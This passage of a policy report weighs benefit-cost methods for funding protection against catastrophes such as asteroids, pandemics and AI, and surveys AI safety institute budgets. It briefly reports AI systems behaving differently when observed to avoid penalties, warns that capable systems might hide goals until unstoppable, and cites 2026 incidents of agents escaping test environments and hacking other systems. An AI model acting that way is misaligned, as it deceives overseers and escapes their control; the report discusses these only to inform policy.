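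The two sides disagree less about spending than about restrictions. A modest research budget that would be worth its cost even at the lowest serious estimate of the risk is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their objection applies most strongly to multiplying a 10% probability by 8 billion lives and using the result to set a budget.

In September 2026 Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety warning, as if an aircraft maker had given the odds of a crash. If the 10% means only "we don't know", nobody should multiply it by a number of deaths to estimate the expected toll.

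### When a mistake is likelier than the catastrophe

Some calculated probabilities are so small that they seem safe to ignore. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, critics feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40), according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

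Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000:

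P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, that is 6,500 expected deaths instead of six or seven.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The safety case for an earlier American collider, which put the probability of one of the dangers at less than two in a billion per year, had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

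That safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to notice if it hadn't, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and the result depends heavily on P(X if not A), the number for which there is least evidence.

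Ord and colleagues address the objection that the same reasoning could seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Independent arguments also help. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger: any black holes would decay, stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so be harmless, and if both claims were wrong, dense stars would not have survived as long as they have.

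For AI the correction matters mainly to people who think the risk is tiny. Suppose somebody has an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, is 95% sure of it, and would put the chance at 1% if it were wrong:

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = about 0.0005

The result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the original estimate. Most published estimates for AI are much higher than one in a million, and the correction can raise or lower them. For example, if someone gives an argument for a 10% risk an even chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, their corrected estimate is 5.5%.

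Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for mistakes in their models, but observe that they cannot use a model to calculate the chance that it is wrong. The 95% and the 1% above are guesses, so although the formula makes it hard to justify near-certainty that AI is safe, it cannot replace the judgements the surveys depend on.

### What would count as progress in AI safety

Astronomers can measure the effect of their spending by counting the asteroids they find. If the catalogue of objects larger than 140 metres grows from 44% to 90% complete, the undiscovered share falls from 56% to 10%. That removes about four fifths of the risk from undiscovered asteroids, assuming the newly found ones are of average danger. Deflecting an asteroid is a separate problem, but NASA has tested deflection once. For pandemics, a health agency can count vaccine factories and the months they need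 to supply most of humanity, then use a model to estimate how many deaths a faster supply would prevent.

Unlike astronomers cataloguing asteroids, AI safety researchers cannot estimate what share of the possible dangers they have dealt with, because nobody knows how many ways a future system could fail. They could instead plant faults in a system and count how many their tests detect, or check whether a system correctly explains its own decisions. In the 2023 survey, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely that users would be able to learn the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices by 2028. Better explanations would be progress, but researchers would still have to judge how much they lower the probability of catastrophe.

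Test results can also mislead because an AI system may behave differently when observed, whereas an asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not a telescope is pointing at it. Shulman and Thornley cite an AI system that avoided a penalty this way. They warn that a much more capable system could have reason to perform well in training and hide its real goal until people could no longer stop it. A programme could then report better results every year while the risk stayed the same.

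Measuring the effect of extra spending also requires estimating what would have happened without it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is difficult for AI. Climate economists can compare a policy with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies would do some safety work anyway because their products have to do what customers want. Without a clear line between that work and additional safety work, it is hard to say which risk the extra money reduces.

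Both AI calculations in the previous section use an assumed figure for how much risk a dollar removes. The experts in the 2025 study estimated the effect of safeguards, not of spending. With practical safeguards in place, they expected only five of the 24 risks, instead of 18, to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This suggests that they think safeguards work, but setting a budget would also require knowing what the safeguards cost and how much each one reduces the risk.

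Of the researchers who answered this question in 2023, 70% thought that society should give safety research higher priority, which supports more government spending but doesn't establish how much. A funder could at least compare the costs of projects that aim at the same intermediate result, such as detecting planted faults. NASA's 2003 team compared telescopes this way, although it could also convert the result into lives saved.

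### A risk that responds to policy

Spending on telescopes doesn't change how many asteroids are heading for Earth. Most pandemics also have natural origins, though laboratory rules can make an accidental release less likely. AI risk depends almost entirely on what companies and governments decide to build. The experts in the 2025 study rated competition between AI developers, or between states, as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities, and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

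Competition can produce a dangerous decision even when most developers are careful. Suppose five companies can each release a system that has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Their estimates of that chance are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, which are right on average, and each will release its system if its own estimate is below 5%. Four hold back, but the most optimistic company releases its system and exposes everyone to the 10% risk. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse, in which the developers who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to act. Funding research helps little if the optimistic company thinks it doesn't need the results.

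A rule that applies to all five companies would prevent the release. For the most advanced systems, the rule would probably have to be international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement covering all the relevant companies and governments to halt the race. Individual governments have begun to intervene. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market. Shortly before, the median expert on the LEAP panel had given a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds.

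Another option is to tax developers for the expected harm they impose on others, as a carbon tax does with emitters. If a system adds a one-in-a-million chance of an event that kills a billion people, it causes 1,000 expected deaths, and at the illustrative $2 million per life the tax would be $2 billion. At one in 10 million it would be $200 million. Officials would therefore need the same uncertain probability to set the tax as to set a budget. Britain avoided a similar problem with carbon by setting a target for emissions and working out the price from that. Officials can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes, but the closest equivalent for AI is perhaps the computing power used to train a system, which is only a rough guide to its danger.

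Rules and delays add little to government spending. Their main drawback is that benefits such as new medicines and higher incomes arrive late or never. The LEAP panel's answers allow a rough estimate of how much a delay could be worth. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If a policy could achieve the full four-point reduction, and the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, each person's risk of death would fall by 0.4 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this is worth $40,000 to each American, or about 2% of GDP a year until 2050. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the reduction is worth ten times as much, or about 19% of GDP a year.

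If AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, it would add about 8% to output in the first year and more in each year after that. Slowing AI down would then do more harm than good if an AI catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, but could be worthwhile for some time if it killed everyone. This comparison may overstate the benefit of delay, because slow progress and low risk may go together for reasons that no policy could reproduce. It also overstates the value of faster growth, since an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer.

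Economists have found arguments for both waiting and speed. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if the harm it may do is irreversible. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth may be safer if humanity is passing through a dangerous period, because it would shorten that period. AI researchers are divided too. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress.

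### Which parts carry over

| Part of the method | Asteroids and pandemics | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying probability, damage and share of risk removed | Works once the inputs are known | Works the same way | Yes |
| Finding the lowest risk at which spending pays | Useful when estimates differ | Useful for budgets of a few billion dollars, much less so for trillions | Yes |
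| Allowing for mistakes in the reasoning | Matters when an estimate is very small | Matters mainly to people who think the risk is tiny | Yes |
| Probability | Counts and physics, or a record of past deaths | Expert judgement, which varies with the people and the wording | With changes: a range in place of one figure |
| Damage | Deaths, estimated for each size of event | Definitions run from $100 billion in losses to extinction | With changes: the question must specify the harm |
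| Cost | Mostly telescopes, vaccines and factories | Also the benefits lost through rules and delays | With changes |
| Effectiveness | Share of asteroids found, or time saved in supplying vaccine | Intermediate results with no known link to the risk | No |
| Treating the hazard as independent of policy | True of asteroids, mostly true of natural pandemics | False, because developers respond to rules and to each other | No: climate policy is a better model |

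## What governments have spent on AI risk and the reasons they gave

Several governments have set up bodies since 2023 to test the most capable AI systems. The two best documented, in Britain and the United States, together cost about $90 million a year before Britain's latest increase. No government appears to have published a benefit-cost analysis of catastrophic AI risk. Between 2023 and 2026, the reasons ministers and officials gave for the spending shifted from the risk of losing control of AI towards national security and economic growth.

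### What the budgets cover

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests new AI models, some before release, and funds outside research on keeping AI under control. DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the next four years to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million but did not state over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the government spreads the money over the three financial years to 2029/30, the institute will have £100 million a year.

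The increase was part of a package of about £600 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the package as largely a defence against health and security threats from AI. These are the package's main security items.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity: a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and drugs or vaccines | 165 |
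| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems | 70 |
| Other cyber defences that use AI | 60 |

Only the £120 million goes to the body that studies whether AI systems themselves are dangerous. The biosecurity money would also help against a natural pandemic, so an analyst could count it as AI safety or pandemic preparedness. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than the government's contribution to biosecurity. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

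The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). For 2027 the White House asked to raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's budget request. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it measures the increase from the 2026 budget rather than from a base adjusted for rising costs. The centre was a priority for the White House, which wanted to cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that individual members of Congress had added. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget.

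The European Union's spending on AI risk is harder to estimate because its AI Office, part of the European Commission, promotes the use of AI as well as enforcing the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff in five units, only one of which dealt with safety. Canada's 2024 budget gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

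Research grants are mostly one-off sums. The British institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend, has over £27 million. That includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, nearly seven times what DSIT had planned for the institute over the same period.

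Private donors matter more for AI risk than for most of the other hazards. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months, four times the American centre's yearly budget. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", without specifying how it would divide the money. AI companies also do their own safety work, but they do not report its cost using a common definition, so any worldwide total for AI safety spending would be a guess.

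### How the reasons changed

The British government committed its first large sum in April 2023, when it put £100 million into a taskforce on the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It wanted Britain to have its own capability and to adopt the technology safely, so economic growth was one of its reasons from the start. By October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was warning that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely, though he added that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute the following month.

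In February 2025 a new government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stressed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The Treasury justified the 2026 funding by arguing that Britain can enjoy AI's economic benefits only if its infrastructure and businesses withstand attacks. The Alignment Project still funds research on keeping advanced AI under control, but the government now presents this work as a way to build public trust.

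The American reasons changed more sharply. The Biden administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the new version as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". A presentation by NIST (2026) in March listed five aims:

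- spreading AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- helping people to use American AI securely
- protecting it from adversaries

None of the five mentions a catastrophe. The 2027 budget request does include testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but the first reason it gives is America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

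In autumn 2026 the centre was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump decided to call AI "Super Intelligence". A bill in Congress would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The European Union has changed its reasons least, perhaps because it wrote them into law. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable models. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to help them comply, which lists loss of control as one of these risks, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation.

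Ministries choose reasons that will win support, as NASA did in its budget requests for asteroid detection, so officials may still worry about extinction after changing their wording. But the reasons they give can influence what they fund. An institute that has to defend its budget on security grounds will find it easier to fund tests of whether AI helps people make weapons than research on systems that nobody has built yet.

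### Budgets without a benefit-cost analysis

NIST's budget request describes threats and tasks but gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor a number of deaths. The target for the extra $16 million is a number of published test reports. With the money, NIST expected to produce eight in 2027 instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029 instead of five. At the 2029 rate, each additional report costs about $2.3 million, and the request gives no estimate of how much a report reduces any risk. Even this target now looks doubtful, because according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research.

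DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending brings £8 of net benefits in the long run. But this is an average across all public research, and most research produces benefits through growth rather than by preventing disasters. British departments have to appraise their spending under *The Green Book*, so an unpublished business case for the institute may exist.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated what the law would cost companies but put no value on avoiding a catastrophe. In 2024 the research organisation RAND assessed the risks from AI and five other catastrophic hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security, but it did not compare the costs and benefits of reducing them.

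The lack of a calculation has affected funding decisions. In June 2026 a House committee considered a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the American centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He then withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know how much the centre needed.

On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, spending the larger sum, $100 million a year for ten years, would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 650,000. That is a very small reduction, but nobody has shown that a few more test reports a year would achieve it.

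### What moved money and rules

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The British government had announced its first £100 million five weeks earlier, so the statement cannot explain that spending. It may have helped bring about the first international summit on AI safety, which Sunak announced about a week after the statement and hosted that November.

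The summit gave governments a deadline, and both Britain and the United States announced their institutes around it. It had much less effect on American budgets. Congress provided up to $10 million for the new institute in 2024 and the same amount for 2026. As with asteroids in the 1990s and 2000s, alarm led to an official task long before it led to much funding. Later summits, in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, focused more on the economic uses of AI.

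In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. The Hürriyet Daily News article *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links these incidents to growing pressure on governments to act.

In Britain the money followed within months. The institute's planned budget had been flat until 2030, so the incidents are a likely cause of the change, though probably not the only one. The chancellor was about to present a yearly budget anyway, and the package also paid for chip design and investments in British AI companies. A month after reducing its pledge to the vaccine fund CEPI to at most £100 million, Britain allocated £100 million to a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. Protection against disease seems to have been easier to fund as part of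 a plan for AI.

In the United States the incidents led to promises from companies. Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies in September and asked them for "tremendous self-policing", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He then created a Super Intelligence Force under four officials, but it has no legal authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not released it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November ABC News still put the American centre's funding at $10 million a year.

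The European Union could respond without new funding because its AI Act was already in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, so the first large case may depend on whether the act applies before a model goes on sale.

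### The sums in proportion

The next table compares the yearly sums. The company spending figure adds up the 2026 plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The 1% of GDP figure comes from Jones's simulations, in about two thirds of which the best budget was at least that high.

| Spending | Per year | Multiple of the American centre |
|---|---|---|
| American centre for AI testing, 2026 | $10 million | 1 |
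| British AI Security Institute, before the increase | $80 million | 8 |
| NASA's planetary defence, 2026 | About $340 million | 34 |
| 1% of American GDP | About $300 billion | 30,000 |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, 2026 | Up to $740 billion | 74,000 |

At that rate, the four companies spend the British institute's yearly budget in about an hour. Public spending on checking the technology is small compared with what companies invest in building it, but this doesn't show how much checking should cost, since testing a product is usually far cheaper than manufacturing it. The comparison with NASA is also imperfect, because most of the agency's planetary defence money in 2026 is for one space telescope, whereas the American centre mainly needs staff and computing power.

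Other public spending on AI is also much larger. The US government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times the centre's yearly budget, although the pledge may cover several years.

### Public concern and willingness to pay

Many people in the United States are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five. It cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited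 about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous.

These polls didn't measure willingness to pay, because the pollsters mentioned neither a price nor a reduction in risk. The American centre costs each American about 3 cents a year, and increasing its budget to $100 million would raise that to about 30 cents. Spending 1% of GDP would cost about $860 per person. Someone who is "very concerned" could gladly pay 30 cents but not $860, or could refuse to pay either because they doubt that the government would spend the money well.

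A person who thinks AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity and a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 3 could both say they are somewhat concerned. People who think AI is developing too fast may want rules that slow it down rather than more public spending.

A better survey would describe a programme, state how much it lowers the risk and name a tax to pay for it. Even then, answers about such small and unfamiliar probabilities might change a great deal with the wording, as they did in the experiments on forecasting extinction. Strong support also does not always lead to funding, as NASA's spending on asteroid monitoring shows.

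### The case for leaving safety to the companies

Opponents of more public spending can argue that it is premature. Obernolte's remark that nobody knows how much the centre needs could justify waiting as easily as spending more. Methods for testing AI change quickly, and a large programme built around today's models might be out of date before it was staffed. Opponents can therefore say that a government should start small, learn which tests predict real failures, and expand later. That is reasonable advice for a budget of billions, but a weak argument against $100 million, because a centre has to test models to learn which tests work. Waiting could also be dangerous if the risk grows faster than an agency can recruit experts.

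Another argument is that the companies should pay. They create the risk and earn the profits, and they have the models, computing power and specialists. NIST's request lists salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for AI research scientists, far below what the leading companies offer. Public money might also pay for safety work that companies would otherwise have done themselves. A government body can also be unreliable. Officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News, and critics fear that the office could alter or tone down their findings to suit the industry.

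Companies, however, will spend less on safety than the public would want, because they might have to pay for only part of the damage they cause. A disaster that killed a million people would cause far more damage than OpenAI or Anthropic could pay for. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a company has policed itself. American regulators do not leave crash tests entirely to carmakers, and OpenAI itself has asked for more money and support for the public centre.

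The organisation that checks AI safety does not have to be the one that pays for it. AI companies could pay a fee for independent tests, just as American utilities pay to protect their grids against solar storms. This would answer the complaint that taxpayers are subsidising a rich industry, but a testing body that depended on fees would need protection from the companies that paid them.

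## Dividing a budget among several possible catastrophes

A government facing several threats does the most good by spending its next dollar on the threat where it prevents the most loss. That may not be the threat with the largest expected loss, because a large loss can be hard to reduce and a small one easy. The table shows three invented hazards that could be funded from a budget of $4 billion a year, with all amounts in billions of dollars.

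| Hazard | Expected loss per year | First billion prevents | Second billion prevents | Third billion prevents | Fourth billion prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The best plan spends $1 billion on hazard A, $2 billion on B and $1 billion on C, even though A causes more than four fifths of the total loss and C causes very little. This prevents $8.8 billion of losses a year. Spending everything on A would prevent $4.2 billion, and dividing the budget in proportion to expected loss would prevent about $6.3 billion.

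The general rule is to move money between threats until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same loss. Planners can't find that point from average returns, as the comparison of NASA's asteroid telescopes showed.

### Posner's comparison of hazards

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, made an early attempt to compare very different catastrophes by benefit and cost in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). A column in Insurance Journal retells the asteroid calculation. Posner valued a life at $2 million. A British task force had estimated a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 that an asteroid would kill at least 1.5 billion people, so

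$2 million × 1.5 billion deaths = $3 quadrillion

$3 quadrillion ÷ 250,000 = $12 billion a year

This corresponds to 6,000 expected deaths a year, almost five times what NASA's 2003 team estimated for all asteroids before any search. Using NASA's figure, the expected loss is about $2.5 billion, still far more than anyone was spending.

Posner also ran the calculation backwards, to infer a probability from what a government spends:

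implied probability = yearly spending ÷ damage

NASA was spending about $4 million a year on asteroid detection when the book came out. Dividing that by $3 quadrillion gives a probability of 1 in 750 million, which is 3,000 times lower than the task force's. An analyst can repeat this for each threat and look for the budgets that imply the least believable probabilities.

Posner's formula assumes the money removes the whole risk, which is rarely true. The American centre for testing AI costs $10 million a year. At $2 million per life, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $16 quadrillion, so the budget implies a 1 in 1.6 billion chance of extinction from AI each year. The superforecasters of 2022 put that chance at roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 80,000 times higher. Congress may be neglecting the risk, or it may expect such a small centre to remove only 1/80,000 of it. Posner's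 method gives the same result in either case, so it is better for finding budgets that need a closer look than for dividing money.

### Why willingness to pay does not add up

The comparisons so far treat each programme as too small to affect the whole economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study large programmes. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and for ever, to avert it. The cost is the permanent tax on consumption needed to fund the programme.

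In their simplest example, each of two catastrophes will certainly halve consumption at some later date unless averted. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. Risk aversion (η) is 2, so utility is −1 divided by consumption, and the example has no discounting.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
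| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert either of the two catastrophes while the other remains, so each project passes a benefit-cost test if it costs 35% of consumption. Averting only one is the best option, though averting both is still better than doing nothing.

People would pay at most 60% of what they have to avert both catastrophes, not 80%. Someone who has already given up 40% has 60% left, so the next 20 points are a third of what remains. That is less than the 35% that the second project costs.

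A second threat also raises the amount people would pay to avert the first. They would pay 40% when both threats exist but 33% if the first were the only one, because the second threat would leave them poorer, and a poor person suffers more from a further loss. An analyst who studies one threat alone, such as climate change or pandemics, can therefore underestimate the benefit of averting it, and then overestimate the benefit of averting several threats by adding up the separate results.

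### The rule for choosing

The full model has any number of catastrophes, which strike at random and can recur. Each strike permanently lowers consumption. To compare projects, Martin and Pindyck convert willingness to pay (w) and cost (τ) into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Here B is the benefit and K the cost. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

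(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, because each new tax falls on people whom earlier taxes have already made poorer. Suppose people would pay 50% of consumption to avert one catastrophe and 20% to avert a second, and that averting them would cost 20% and 15% respectively. With η = 2, the benefit B is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and the cost K is 0.25 and 0.18.

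| Catastrophes averted | 1 + benefits | Product of costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 2 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Second only | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Both | 2.25 | 1.47 | 1.53 |

The second project is worthwhile alone but not in addition to the first. Once society has decided to avert the first catastrophe, the second must satisfy

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁

In the example, the benefit must be at least twice the cost but is only 1.4 times the cost. The second project would pass if its tax were below about 11%.

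Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also fail. In another of their examples, averting one catastrophe costs 33% of consumption and people would pay 50%, while averting each of two others costs 20% and people would pay 37.5%. Averting the first has the highest score of any single project, at 1.33. Averting all three scores 1.37, but the best choice is to avert only the other two, which scores 1.41. A project that costs more than people would pay for it is never worth including. Beyond that there is no general shortcut, so an analyst has to compare every possible set of projects. For seven threats, there are 128 sets.

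Martin and Pindyck tried this with seven threats, using numbers they call rough and partly speculative. The table gives losses and costs as shares of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert if η = 2? | Avert if η = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | Yes |
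| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | No |

Every threat passes the test when considered alone, at both levels of risk aversion. Higher risk aversion favours protection against rare but severe losses, so it adds climate change to the list and removes bioterrorism. Evidence about hazards cannot settle which list to use, because Martin and Pindyck treat the level of risk aversion, η, as a choice for policymakers.

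Few real programmes eliminate a threat, but the rule still works if B is multiplied by the share of the risk a programme removes. If people would pay 50% of consumption to remove a risk when η = 2, they would pay 33% to halve it, which is more than half as much.

These interactions matter little for present budgets. With the list above, a further project would need a benefit of about 1.5 times its cost if η = 2 and 4.8 times if η = 4. The asteroid search that NASA costed in 2003 had a benefit-cost ratio of 38 in the central case. The size of the budget that Congress approves is what limits such programmes. The interactions would matter much more if a government seriously considered the proposal to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI.

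### When catastrophes kill

The 2015 model expresses every harm as lost consumption, but *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) includes deaths directly. An earlier version, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, explains that the difference is large because lower consumption reduces people's utility slightly, while death eliminates it. If the value of a statistical life is six times lifetime consumption, a pandemic that kills 2% of people is as bad as losing at least 10% of consumption.

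This raises the priority of lethal threats relative to those that mainly destroy output. Martin and Pindyck find that people would pay 10% or more of yearly consumption to avoid major pandemics. Fan and colleagues put the expected loss from influenza pandemics at 0.7% of world income. The first figure is higher partly because it includes people's aversion to large losses and the risk of economic contractions that would make a pandemic harder to bear.

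When threats could cause extinction, averting one increases the value of averting another. Jones points out that other existential risks would enter the AI model through the discount factor, because they make people who survive AI less likely to live out their lives. If two independent threats each have a 10% chance of killing everybody, removing one raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, a gain of nine percentage points. Removing the other then raises it to 100%, a gain of ten.

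### Britain's grid

Governments compare threats with much simpler tools. British officials place each threat on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The UK government's latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks and scenarios. The bands below are from the previous year's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood: chance within five years | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
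|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials assess the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years. They score the impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that they still find plausible, by combining deaths and costs with other harms such as disruption to essential services. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they gave a pandemic an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, or about 1% to 6% a year.

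The top impact band has no upper limit, so on deaths alone, a disaster that kills 2,000 people scores the same as one that kills half a million. This hides the differences that matter most for a budget meant to prevent global catastrophes. Officials also generally left out events with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000, according to an older method document made public by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). That rule excludes a strike by an asteroid larger than a kilometre, however many people it would kill.

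The register is a planning tool, and its method suits hospitals and local authorities, which need to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and mass casualties. The scores do not cover what protection costs or how well it works, so a finance ministry cannot use them to identify which protection offers the best value for money.

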